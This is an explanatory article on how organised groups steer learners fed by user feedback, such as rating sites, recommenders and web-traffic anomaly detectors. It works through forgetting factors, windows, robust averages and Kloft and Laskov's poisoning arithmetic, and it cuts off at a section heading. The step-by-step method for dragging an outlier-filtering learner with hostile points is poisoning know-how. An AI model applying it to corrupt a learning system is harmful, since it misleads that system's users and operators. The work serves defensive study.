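# How organised groups steer systems that learn quickly from users, from Microsoft Tay to review bombing

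## How a system that learns from users weighs new feedback against old

When a system bases its output on users' ratings, votes or messages, the weight it gives new feedback relative to old determines how easily an organised group can move it. Suppose a product has 10,000 ratings that average 8 out of 10, and then 100 people each rate it 1. A website that averages every rating ever cast will lower the score from 8.00 to 7.93, while one that averages only the last 100 will show a score of 1.

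Which site has the better score depends on who the 100 people are. If they belong to a forum with a grudge, the first site's score is better. If they are customers whose product stopped working after an update, the second site's score is more accurate and the first site's is badly out of date. Even if every later customer also gave a 1, it would take 10,000 such ratings to bring the first site's score halfway to 1.

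The same problem arises beyond review sites. Social networks reorder trending lists as people post and vote, and companies adjust chatbots based on which answers users rate thumbs up or thumbs down. "Learner" here means any system whose output changes with users' feedback, from a plain average score to a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies.

### Why designers make learners forget

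The simplest reason to give new feedback more weight is that products change. Google Play, the app store for Android phones, used to show a lifetime average for every app. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Google Play ratings system overhauled to account for recent scores*, Google gave recent ratings more weight from August 2019 because developers wanted a score for "a more current version of your app, not what it was years ago". Google did not disclose the weights. Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* explains that app scores follow current ratings because apps gain and lose features, while books, films and television shows keep a lifetime average.

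Language also changes, which matters for any system that learns to classify text. *HALTT* (2026), a project to build a dictionary of hateful terms across more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech filters were much less accurate on text from a different period than their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 large language models for the same weakness, since earlier work had focused on older kinds of model.

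A system meant to track what people value also has to adapt as their values change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early life shapes people's core values, so a society's values shift as new generations replace old ones. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled populations that use AI frequently and warned of value lock-in, in which AI systems that do not adapt help to keep outdated norms in place.

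It is much less clear which changes the system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's moral preferences over time and left open which of a person's successive preferences an AI should adopt. Its findings also show that records of people's choices reveal little about how or why they changed their minds. A star rating has the same limitation because it comes without a reason.

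The speed of a change in feedback does not reliably show whether it is genuine or organised. *PEARL* (2026), which tests methods for selective forgetting, describes real changes in preference as typically gradual, though with periods of rapid change before people settle. A faulty software update can also anger thousands of previously satisfied customers overnight. A system that learns slowly to resist organised campaigns would therefore also be slow to respond to sudden but genuine changes.

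### Three kinds of inertia

Inertia is a learner's resistance to new feedback. It can come from a long memory, from an update threshold or from a delay.

Memory is how much past feedback still counts. The simplest way to limit it is a sliding window, which counts only the most recent *n* items or those from the last *T* days. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024) explain in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* that a short window leaves little data to estimate from, while a long one takes longer to adapt. Every item in the window has equal weight, which drops to zero when the item leaves. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) lists sudden jumps among the drawbacks of this method. A burst of votes moves the score when it enters the window and again when it drops out.

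The usual alternative lets old feedback fade. At each update the learner multiplies the weight of everything it has already counted by a forgetting factor, λ, a number between 0 and 1. If *s* is the current score and *x* is the new rating, the new score is

*s′ = λs + (1 − λ)x*

With λ = 0.99, the new rating gets 1% of the weight and the old score keeps 99%. A rating of 1 therefore lowers a score of 8 to 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.93. This single hostile vote lowers the score about as much as all 100 lowered the lifetime average in the earlier example.

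Luxenberg and Boyd trace the method's introduction into statistics to a 1956 work by Brown on forecasting demand. Part of its appeal is that the computer needs to store only the current score.

Effective memory and half-life both summarise how long such a memory lasts. A rating that is *k* updates old has λᵏ times the weight of the newest one, and those weights add up to 1/(1 − λ). That sum is the effective memory, *N*. The rule carries as much total weight as a window of *N* equally weighted ratings. The half-life is the number of updates it takes for a rating's weight to halve, which is ln(½)/ln λ, or about 0.69*N* when λ is close to 1. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), a paper on sharing resources fairly over time, gives both measures for several values of λ. When λ is 0.9, the effective memory is 10 and the half-life is 6.6 updates. When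 λ is 0.99, they are 100 and 69.

With λ = 0.99, *N* is 100, but ratings more than 100 updates old still hold about 37% of the weight. After the 100 hostile votes, the fading score is 3.6, while the average over a window of 100 ratings is 1. If 100 ordinary ratings of 8 follow, the window average returns to 8, but the fading score recovers only to 6.4. The fading score therefore falls less than the window average and takes longer to recover, even though both have the same nominal memory.

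As the same fairness paper shows, the newest item in a lifetime average of *t* items has a weight of 1/*t*, which keeps shrinking as items accumulate, whereas under a forgetting factor λ it settles at 1 − λ. A lifetime average is therefore slow to change only once it includes many items. If a product has ten ratings averaging 8, a single rating of 1 lowers the average to 7.4, so a group that arrives on the day of release can move it easily.

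These formulas are exact for a running score but may be a poor guide to more complicated learners. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) studied a forecasting model with far more adjustable parameters than data points. It found that cutting λ from 1 to 0.9, which reduces the effective memory to ten items, left the model's errors nearly unchanged. A language model's effective memory probably needs to be measured by experiment rather than calculated from a setting.

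The second kind of inertia, an update threshold, is the amount of evidence a learner requires before it changes its output. Google Play has a mild one, since apps with very few ratings are exempt from the recency rule. More elaborate versions use a change detector, which gives new data extra weight only after it detects a shift. The 2016 anomaly-detection paper calls this "informed" adaptation, as opposed to "blind" adaptation, which uses a fixed window or factor. A threshold works very well against a few stray votes but gives no further protection against a crowd large enough to cross it. A change detector could even help such a crowd, because a sudden mass of hostile votes looks like a shift and may make the learner adapt faster during the attack.

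Finally, a system can wait before counting feedback. Some systems combine this delay with a threshold. Kotaku Australia reported that Steam, the main shop for PC games, would add a score for the past month beside the lifetime one, but only for games with enough reviews and at least 45 days on sale. Delayed votes still count in full once the wait is over, but somebody has time to look at them first. Even a one-day delay can matter. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, was online for only about sixteen hours.

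### Memory in votes and memory in days

A designer who gives a system a memory window must also choose whether to measure it in items or in time. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) gives the standard definitions: a count-based window holds a fixed number of items, while a time-based window covers a fixed period, however many items fall in it. The two are interchangeable when votes arrive at a steady rate. Real feedback has idle stretches and bursts, as *Optimal Matrix Sketching over Sliding Windows* (2024) notes, and the votes from an organised campaign arrive in a burst.

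Suppose a product gets 50 ratings a day, averaging 8. A window of the last 1,500 votes and a window of the last 30 days then hold the same ratings. One afternoon, 2,000 people rate the product 1. Within hours, their votes push nearly all the others out of the 1,500-vote window, and its score falls to just above 1. The 30-day window still holds its 1,500 ordinary ratings alongside the 2,000 hostile ones, so its score falls only to 4.0.

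If the learner instead averages each day's votes separately and then averages the 30 daily figures, the flood controls only one figure in 30. The score drops to 7.77, and it would still be 7.77 if the crowd were ten times as large. A forgetting factor limits the flood's effect in the same way if the learner applies it once a day to that day's average instead of once per vote.

The drawback of this protection is that a day with three ratings counts as much as a day with 2,000, so a patient group could do more with a few votes on each of many quiet days than with a huge number on one day. The score is also slow to reflect real changes in quality. If an update ruins the product and every customer now gives it a 1, the score takes 15 days to fall halfway to 1, whether 50 people complain each day or 5,000.

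### Campaigns, review bombs and brigades

A coordinated campaign is feedback from people or accounts that act together to change what a system learns, whatever their motive. It can come from many people or from one person with many accounts, and it can be praise or blame.

Detecting coordination leaves open whether the feedback is honest. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers and treats authenticity and harmfulness as separate dimensions of coordination. Activists and fans often coordinate under their own identities. In one case from the review, teenagers organised on TikTok in June 2020 to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not mean to attend, which inflated the expected turnout. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as "coordinated inauthentic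 behavior", because the teenagers had neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook's users. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the opposite example of a lone user with one fake account, who is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. The same paper notes that researchers detect coordination fairly well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

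Review bombing means posting a mass of ratings in a short time to move a product's score, often over something other than its quality. Valve, which owns Steam, tells game developers in its Steamworks guidance, *User Reviews*, to find out where a review bomb came from, because they may have broken a feature. Valve also accepts complaints about a company's business practices as valid feedback, but promises to leave surges unrelated to the product out of the score.

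Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, distinguish judgements of fact, such as whether a game runs well, from judgements of value, such as whether its maker behaves ethically. Someone who gives a game 0 on moral grounds may be sincere. They checked 51,120 English-language reviews of the video game *The Last of Us Part II*, the target of a huge review bomb in 2020, for signs of fakery such as all-digit usernames and near-identical texts, and flagged 1,722, or 3.4%. This is a minimum, since well-made fakes are hard to detect, but it is little evidence of large-scale fakery.

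Brigading is when members of one group go together to vote or comment somewhere else. *Brigading*, a guide from the moderator-support nonprofit IFTAS, uses the word more broadly, for almost any coordinated mass activity, including false abuse reports and floods of good or bad reviews. More usefully, it advises volunteer moderators to look for evidence of coordination and of an intent to overwhelm, because a controversial post can draw hundreds of angry replies from people who have never been in contact. An average rating doesn't take such evidence into account, so 300 ratings of 1 have the same effect on it whether a forum organised them or 300 buyers independently had a bad experience in the same week.

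Some campaigns even make a learning system more accurate. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses recommendation systems that infer one person's tastes from those of similar people. With limited data, such a system can miss a minority's tastes entirely and recommend popular items to everybody. If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the system may pick up the minority's preferences. The boost must be large enough for the system to detect, but not so large that it treats the helpers as members of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, coordinated boosting of ten niche books and their authors significantly improved recommendations for the intended readers, with very little loss of overall accuracy. The simulated group included 80% of the readers who mainly wanted the most popular books, so the result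 is little evidence of what small groups could do.

Oddly, the helpers in this case misreport their own tastes, yet their slightly false signals make the outcome more accurate. The impulse is not rare. In an online survey of 100 people by the same researchers, 32 had at some point engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

Coordination and insincerity are not reliable signs that a learner should ignore feedback, and inertia slows the learner's response to campaigns and genuine changes in opinion alike. It therefore has to be judged by its effect on responsiveness, meaning how soon the learner registers a genuine change in what users think, as well as by what it keeps out. For any episode in which an organised group moved a learner, we should ask how much inertia would have blunted the campaign, and how long the same learner, with that much inertia, would have taken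 to follow a genuine change in its users' views.

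## How many votes it takes to move a learner with short or long memory

A group usually needs more votes to move a score if the learner has a long memory. How many more depends on how far the group wants to move the score and how many other people vote in the meantime. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out both relationships for a simple learner.

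One learner studied in computer security guards a web server by learning what ordinary requests look like and raising an alarm when one looks too different. Ordinary traffic changes over time, so the learner keeps updating itself from the requests it accepts. Attackers can keep sending slightly unusual requests until the learner treats a real attack as normal. This is a form of poisoning, which means supplying feedback or data chosen to teach a learner something false or harmful. The arithmetic of this attack also applies to a running score.

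### A score that ignores outlying votes

The learner represents each request as a point and keeps a running centre, an average of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point only if the point lies within a fixed radius *r* of the current centre, and discards it otherwise. Each accepted point shifts the centre a little. A rating system that worked this way would ignore any vote too far from the current score. If the score were 8 and the radius 2, it would count a rating of 6 but ignore a rating of 1.

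To drag such a score down to 1, a group's members have to vote 6, wait for the score to fall, then vote slightly lower, and so on, because voting 1 from the start would have no effect. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) illustrates this with a circle that shifts step by step until it covers the attackers' target. Displacement, *D*, is how far a campaign has moved the learner's estimate from where it would otherwise be. Kloft and Laskov measure it in radii, so in the rating example a displacement of 1 is two points.

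These results assume that the attackers know how the learner works and where its centre is at every moment. That is pessimistic for a web server but quite realistic for a rating site, which displays its score to everyone. It is less realistic to expect an angry crowd to vote 6 when its members want to vote 1.

If a new point *x* has a weight of 1/*m* in the average, it moves the centre *c* by (*x* − *c*)/*m*. The learner rejects any point more than *r* from *c*, so a single vote can move the centre by at most *r*/*m*, or 1/*m* radii. Attackers achieve this maximum by placing every point at the edge of the accepted range, in the direction they want the centre to move. The number of votes they need depends on whether *m* grows during the campaign.

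### Unlimited memory and fixed memory

Suppose that the learner never forgets, and that it holds *n* honest points when the campaign begins. The first hostile point is number *n* + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) radii. The next moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* hostile points the displacement is

*D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)*

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*, which is ln(*n* + *i*) − ln *n*. Rearranging it shows that the attackers need at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. This minimum grows exponentially with the distance they want to cover, a result that Nelson and Joseph first obtained in 2006.

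Now suppose that the learner has a fixed memory of *n* points. Each new point gets a weight of 1/*n* and the old centre keeps the rest, which is the forgetting-factor rule with λ = 1 − 1/*n*. Each hostile point moves the centre by 1/*n* radii, however many came before it, so

*D = i/n*

The cost now rises only in proportion to the distance. For a learner that starts with 1,000 honest votes, the two formulas give these approximate figures:

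| Displacement, in radii | Hostile votes needed, unlimited memory | Hostile votes needed, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Moving a learner five radii takes about 29 times as many hostile votes if its memory is unlimited than if its memory stays a fixed size, but moving it a tenth of a radius takes only five more votes. The extra protection comes entirely from votes that accumulate during the campaign, and a short campaign adds few. Memory that keeps growing therefore protects mainly against large displacements. Protection against small ones depends on how many votes the learner already held. If it starts with 10,000 honest votes, moving it a tenth of a radius takes roughly 1,000 hostile votes whether or not its memory keeps growing.

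The fixed-memory formula is exact for a fading memory. A sliding window that drops its oldest vote is easier to move, because each hostile vote replaces an honest one from around the original score, which is further from the hostile vote than the current centre is. If honest votes average the original score, then by the same kind of calculation 694 hostile votes move a 1,000-vote window by one radius, and 1,000 move it by 1.72 radii.

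Kloft and Laskov also examined a window that discards whichever stored point is most similar to the new one, which preserves variety in the memory. In simulations with a window of 100 points and 500 hostile ones, the displacement still grew linearly, and for data with many dimensions it grew faster than under the fading rule. They concluded that no fixed memory is secure against someone who controls all the incoming data. They suggested a large window as a compromise, because a learner with unlimited memory loses its ability to adjust.

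### When honest people keep voting

These formulas assume that nobody else votes during the campaign. That is a fair approximation for a flood of votes that lasts one afternoon, but not for a campaign that lasts months. Kloft and Laskov therefore also considered attackers who supply only a fraction of the incoming data, the campaign share ν.

Take the fixed memory of *n* votes again. With probability ν the next vote is hostile and moves the centre forward by 1/*n* radii. With probability 1 − ν it is honest. Honest votes average the original score, so an honest vote pulls the centre back by *D*/*n* on average, where *D* is the displacement so far. The expected change per vote is

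*[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n*

The pull of the honest votes gets stronger as the centre moves away from them. It cancels the push of the hostile votes when *D* = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement cannot exceed that. A campaign that supplies 5% of the votes can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, one that supplies 20% by a quarter of a radius, and one that supplies half by a full radius. To move the centre by *D*, a group needs at least *D*/(1 + *D*) of all votes, which is 83% for five radii.

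The window length *n* does not appear in this ceiling. It affects only how long the campaign takes, since the expected displacement after *i* votes from everybody is

*(1 − [1 − (1 − ν)/n]^i) × ν/(1 − ν)*

A campaign that casts 20% of the votes reaches half its maximum effect on a learner with a memory of 1,000 votes after 866 votes, about 173 of them hostile. If the learner has a memory of 10,000 votes, the campaign needs ten times as many. The maximum effect is the same for a learner that never forgets. If that learner starts with 1,000 honest votes, the campaign reaches the halfway point after about 1,380 more votes, and progress after that is much slower.

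A long memory is therefore a good defence against people who will lose interest. If 500 hostile votes arrive in one burst and nobody else votes, they move a learner with a 1,000-vote memory by half a radius and one with a 10,000-vote memory by a twentieth of a radius. A long memory works poorly against a group that supplies a fifth of the votes every week for as long as necessary.

The ceiling applies to the expected displacement, and random variation can move the centre past it for a while, especially when the memory is short. Kloft and Laskov proved that this variation shrinks as the window grows. In a simulation with a campaign share of 5% and a window of 100,000 points, the displacement followed the formula closely over 500,000 updates.

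An ordinary rating site has no radius and counts every vote. If honest votes average *h*, campaign votes average *v*, and the campaign casts a fraction ν of all votes, the overall average settles at (1 − ν)*h* + ν*v*. The campaign therefore moves the average by ν(*h* − *v*). When honest users give 8 and a fifth of the votes are 1s, the average falls by 1.4 points to 6.6. With a radius of 2, the same campaign could lower the score by only half a point.

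The comparison reverses for a large enough campaign. A campaign can move a plain average no further than the end of the scale, and it gets that far only if it supplies every vote. The formula ν/(1 − ν) has no such limit, because the attackers keep placing their points just ahead of a moving centre. It also generously assumes that the learner keeps accepting honest votes throughout.

Suppose every honest vote is an 8. Once the score falls below 6, the learner rejects all of these votes as outliers, so the group can push the score down to 1. A campaign with 51% of the votes could do this, whereas it would lower a plain average only to 4.4. The score would stay at 1 after the group had left, because new ratings of 8 would be too far from it to count. The same filter would discard the 1s of customers whose product had really broken.

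Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms, meaning honest points that the learner rejects. If their rate exceeds a set limit, α, the operator stops the learning and restores an earlier, safe version. With this rule in place the ceiling becomes

*[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]*

For a campaign share of 5% and a limit of 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the 0.053 of the simpler formula.

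### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2012), the journal version of the paper, describes the experiments in more detail. The researchers recorded ten days of web traffic at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and randomly sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests. They also generated 69 examples from 20 classes of attack with Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to look for weaknesses.

In the first experiment, attackers supplied all the new data to a learner that stored 250 points and replaced the most similar one each time a new point arrived. The attackers had to overwrite only 2% to 35% of the stored points before the learner accepted their attack as normal. They progressed at about half the speed the fading-memory formula predicts, partly because real requests can only approximate the ideal hostile point.

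The researchers then calculated what share of the traffic each class of attack would need to succeed. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the learner's boundary, so they would need between 5.5% and 15.2%. Simulated campaigns agreed well with these figures. The most distant attack, predicted to need 15.2%, failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The nearest, predicted to need 5.5%, failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

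All 20 attacks needed to move the learner less than a fifth of a radius, and over that distance unlimited memory would have protected it very little. If the learner had started with 1,000 points, unlimited memory would have raised the number of hostile points needed for the most distant attack from 179 to 196. The attackers' share of the traffic mattered far more. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% to 20% of the traffic on a busy website could be prohibitively expensive. But on a page that gets 20 honest reviews a week, four extra reviewers would exceed 15%.

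They also tested the false-alarm rule. The learner began with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid interrupting normal operation. They suggested storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before the learner uses any of it, to get a reliable estimate of the rate.

This rule would be harder to apply to ratings. In the experiment, the researchers measured false alarms on a separate set of requests they knew to be harmless. A review site has no such set, although ratings from long-standing customers might serve as a rough substitute. A hostile group might also trigger the rule on purpose, which would freeze the score. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that use junk data to cause false alarms but don't analyse them.

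### Medians and trimmed means

A site can also limit the effect of extreme votes, without rejecting any in advance, by using a median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle vote when all the votes are sorted. A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the votes at each end and averages the rest. With either method, a rating of 1 has no more influence than any other rating below the median or in the discarded portion.

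Suppose 10% of honest users rate a product 6, 20% rate it 7, 35% rate it 8, 30% rate it 9 and 5% rate it 10, for an average of 8. A campaign then adds ratings of 1. The trimmed mean in this table discards the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of votes.

| Campaign share | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7 |
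| 51% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1 |

The trimmed mean works well until the campaign's share of the votes exceeds the fraction discarded at each end. Hostile votes beyond that fraction count in full, and when the campaign has 40% of the votes, the trimmed mean is hardly better than the plain average. The median works until the campaign has half the votes, then fails completely. Against a majority, the plain average is the least bad of the three.

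The median's good performance here also depends on honest users broadly agreeing. If 55% of them give a 10 and 45% give a 1, the median is 10, but a campaign that casts just over 9% of all votes can lower it to 1. Products that divide opinion are probably the most likely to attract campaigns, so this weakness matters in practice.

Even the best possible method has little usable data when a campaign's share of the votes approaches one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) proves that when data follow a bell curve and a capable adversary corrupts *k* of *N* points, estimating the average is at least as hard as estimating it from *N* − 2*k* clean points. By that measure, 1,000 votes that include 450 hostile ones are worth no more than 100 honest votes.

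The table assumes that a campaign can only add votes. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) considers a stronger adversary, who inspects the honest data and then chooses which points to replace. A group on a review site could come close to this by using false abuse reports to get favourable reviews removed. In the example above, adding 200 ratings of 1 to 800 honest ones lowers the average to 6.6, while replacing the 200 highest of 1,000 honest ratings with 1s lowers it to 6.35.

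With all these methods, a campaign's effect depends on its share of the votes that currently count, which depends on how long the system counts each vote. If a site also counts 100,000 older votes, 2,000 votes cast in an afternoon are under 2% of the total, but they were a majority in the earlier example of a 30-day window. There they lowered the average from 8 to 4.0, and they would have lowered the median even further, to 1.

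Grouping the votes by day first, as in that example, solves this problem. If the site takes the median of the 30 daily averages, the score stays at 8. This is a version of a standard technique called median-of-means. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) analyses how well the technique resists an adversary who can choose which data points to alter. To defeat the daily version, a group would have to dominate the voting on about half of the days, but a real collapse in quality would go unnoticed for just as long.

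### When opinion changes during a campaign

The calculations so far treat honest opinion as constant. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the average of the honest data changes once, at an unknown moment, while up to a fixed share of the data may be corrupt at any time. The aim is to detect the genuine change quickly, with few false alarms.

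Tang and colleagues proved that when some of the data is corrupt, some changes are too small for any method to detect reliably, however long it runs. For data without extreme outliers, the smallest detectable change is roughly the corrupt share multiplied by the typical spread of the honest data, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If 5% of the data is corrupt, a genuine shift much smaller than 5% of that spread can go undetected.

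A campaign can hide a change in honest ratings. Suppose honest ratings average 8 and a campaign with 10% of the votes gives only 1s, making the overall average 7.3. The product then gets worse and honest ratings fall to 7. If the campaign switches to 10s at the same moment, the overall average is still 7.3. A site that looked at the full spread of votes might notice this switch, but the proof shows that, for small enough shifts, an adversary can arrange the corrupt data so that no statistic reveals the difference.

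For shifts above the limit, the delay falls with the square of the shift's size, so a shift twice as large takes about a quarter as many votes to confirm. For very large shifts, the delay stops falling and depends mainly on how much of the data is corrupt.

The researchers' own detector compares early feedback with recent feedback, using medians for short stretches and a more efficient robust average for longer ones. Its delay is close to the theoretical minimum, but the operator must specify in advance the largest share of feedback that could be corrupt. The guarantees apply only when that share is below 9%, far less than in a review bomb that supplies most of a week's votes.

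Other researchers study bandit problems, in which a system, such as a recommendation system, chooses what to show and gets feedback only on what it has shown. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse the system does than if it had made the best single choice throughout. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) applies this approach to systems that learn to rank lists from clicks, some of which may come from fake users.

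The guarantees have improved much since 2018. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the first methods had a bound in which the amount of corruption multiplied the ordinary regret. A year later, other researchers found a method whose bound only adds the corruption to the ordinary regret. This additive form has become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026).

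*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies a much harder setting, in which the true value of each option can change in any way from one round to the next and an adversary can also falsify the feedback after seeing what the system chose. Such an adversary does the most damage by concentrating on options that the system rarely tries. If the system shows an item only 1% of the time, a common method multiplies each response to it by 100 to compensate, so a single fake click also counts 100 times.

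Liu and colleagues had already proved an additive bound for this setting in 2024, but the part unrelated to corruption was larger than necessary. Di and Gu's method limits the amplification and removes that excess. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret is at most what it would be without corruption, plus an amount proportional to the total corruption. No method can do substantially better on the part due to corruption. The operator needs to know a limit on the total corruption in advance.

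This bound has a similar implication to Kloft and Laskov's ceiling. A single burst of false feedback does a fixed amount of damage, which becomes negligible when spread over enough later decisions, but a group that keeps supplying the same share of the feedback can add to the damage indefinitely. The bound compares the system with the best single choice for the whole period, so it does not show how quickly the system would follow a lasting change in what users want.

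Some learners are far more fragile than these results suggest, because one item of feedback can change many parts of them at once. Nelson's dissertation includes experiments on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. The attackers sent messages packed with ordinary words, which the filter learned to associate with spam. When the training data already contained 10,000 messages, adding 101 hostile ones, or about 1% of the total, made the filter unusable. The same may be true of language models, which have far more adjustable parts.

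## What slow learning costs when opinion has really changed

The formulas for a hostile group's progress apply equally to customers whose opinion has really changed. Take a score that follows the forgetting-factor rule with an effective memory of *N* votes. Past votes averaged *h*, and from now on every new vote is *v*. Each new vote closes 1/*N* of the remaining gap between the score and *v*, so a fraction (1 − 1/*N*)ᵐ of the gap remains after *m* votes. Unless the memory is very short, that is almost exactly exp(−*m*/*N*). The score has therefore moved a fraction

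*1 − exp(−m/N)*

of the way from *h* to *v*, whoever cast the votes and for whatever reason.

If a burst of *m* hostile votes may move the score at most a tenth of the way towards their value, exp(−*m*/*N*) must be at least 0.9, which requires a memory *N* of about 9.5*m* votes. When opinion really changes, the score then needs 2.3*N* votes, or about 22*m*, to move nine tenths of the way to the new level. For example, a site that limits the effect of 500 hostile votes to a tenth needs a memory of about 4,750 votes. If a faulty update makes every new rating a 1 instead of an 8, the score takes nearly 11,000 ratings to fall from 8 to 1.7, which is about seven months at 50 ratings a day.

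A designer who tolerates more movement gets a faster learner:

| How far the burst may move the score | Memory needed | Votes to register half of a genuine change | Votes to register nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the way | 19.5*m* | 13.5*m* | 45*m* |
| 10% | 9.5*m* | 6.6*m* | 22*m* |
| 20% | 4.5*m* | 3.1*m* | 10*m* |
| 50% | 1.4*m* | *m* | 3.3*m* |

The factor of 22 applies only to a fading memory. With a sliding window of 10*m* votes, a burst of *m* hostile votes also moves the score only a tenth of the way, and the window registers nine tenths of a genuine change after 9*m* votes. A lifetime average that holds 9*m* votes when the burst arrives gives the same protection but takes 81*m* votes to register the change. The window registers a genuine change soonest, but it starts to recover from a burst later than the fading score does. After 500 hostile votes, a 5,000-vote window stays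 a tenth of the way down for the next 4,500 votes, whereas the fading score starts to recover with the next honest vote.

If the learner averages each day's votes first, the equation holds with days in place of votes. If a one-day flood can move the learner's estimate only a tenth of the way, a genuine change takes 22 days to register, however many people take part in the flood. Applying the same limit to a week-long campaign raises the delay to 22 weeks.

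### Smaller errors that last longer

A longer memory makes a burst's effect smaller but longer-lasting. In the earlier example, 100 ratings of 1 lowered a fading score with a memory of 100 votes from 8 to 3.6. With a memory of 1,000, the same ratings lower it only to 7.33, but the score then takes 693 honest votes to recover half of the loss, instead of 69. The total error, summed over every vote from the start of the burst, is 700 points in both cases, because each hostile vote's weight in the average always adds up to 1 over time.

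If harm is proportional to the size of the error and the number of people who see it, a longer memory does not reduce the harm from a burst. It only increases the harm when opinion has really changed, because the total error then grows in proportion to *N*. A long memory helps when large errors do disproportionate harm, for example when a low score removes a product from a shop's recommendations, or when a chatbot becomes abusive. If harm grows with the square of the error, the longer memory in this example reduces the total harm from a burst by about seven eighths.

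### The best memory when there is no campaign

Individual votes vary even when nobody is attacking, so a score with a very short memory jumps about when opinion hasn't changed. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains when the best possible forecast is a fading average, which gives older observations less weight. Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income this way, and John Muth showed in 1960 that the method is optimal when the quantity of interest takes random steps and each observation equals that quantity plus independent noise.

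For ratings, this means that true average opinion drifts by a random step of variance *q* between one vote and the next, and that individual votes scatter around it with variance *r*. If each new vote has a weight of *g* = 1/*N*, the score's mean squared error is approximately

*gr/2 + q/(2g)*

A longer memory reduces the error from noise in the votes, *gr*/2, but increases the error from lagging behind moving opinion. Here *g* is the weight on each new vote, *q* is the variance of the drift in opinion, and *r* is the variance of the noise. The total error is smallest when *g* is about √(*q*/*r*). In QuantEcon's example, the noise has five times the standard deviation of the drift, so this rule gives a weight of 0.2, while the exact answer is 0.181. The approximation improves as the drift gets slower.

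With *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.0001, the best weight is 0.01, which means a memory of 100 votes. Opinion typically moves about a tenth of a point over 100 votes, and the mean squared error is 0.010. A memory of 1,000 votes raises the error about fivefold, to 0.050, and a memory of ten votes raises it to about the same level.

The fivefold increase amounts to a rise in the typical error from 0.1 points to only 0.22. In return, a burst of 100 votes moves the score 10% of the way instead of 63%. Many sites would probably accept that exchange if opinion only drifted slowly and at random.

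Some more complicated learners follow a similar rule. *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on simulations that track a live mobile phone network, derives an upper limit on the error of a model with many parameters and a forgetting factor λ. The value of 1 − λ that minimises this limit is proportional to the speed of the drift divided by the noise.

The square-root rule assumes random drift, in which opinion often reverses and partly cancels the lag. If opinion instead falls by 0.01 points with every vote, *q* is still 0.0001, but a score with a memory of 100 votes ends up a full point behind. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) analyses the worst case for a given amount of squared movement and finds a cube root in place of the square root. With the same figures, the cube-root rule gives a memory of about 17 votes. In the worst case, no method, even one that can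 see future votes, can beat this rule by more than a constant factor, provided the amount of movement lies within a certain range.

Khodadadian also allowed for errors that persist from one observation to the next, as they might if voters copy each other or arrive together from the same forum. Averaging removes such errors more slowly. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive errors and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the effect is the same as tripling the noise variance, and the memory that minimises the worst-case error becomes 44% longer.

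### How far real averages fall behind

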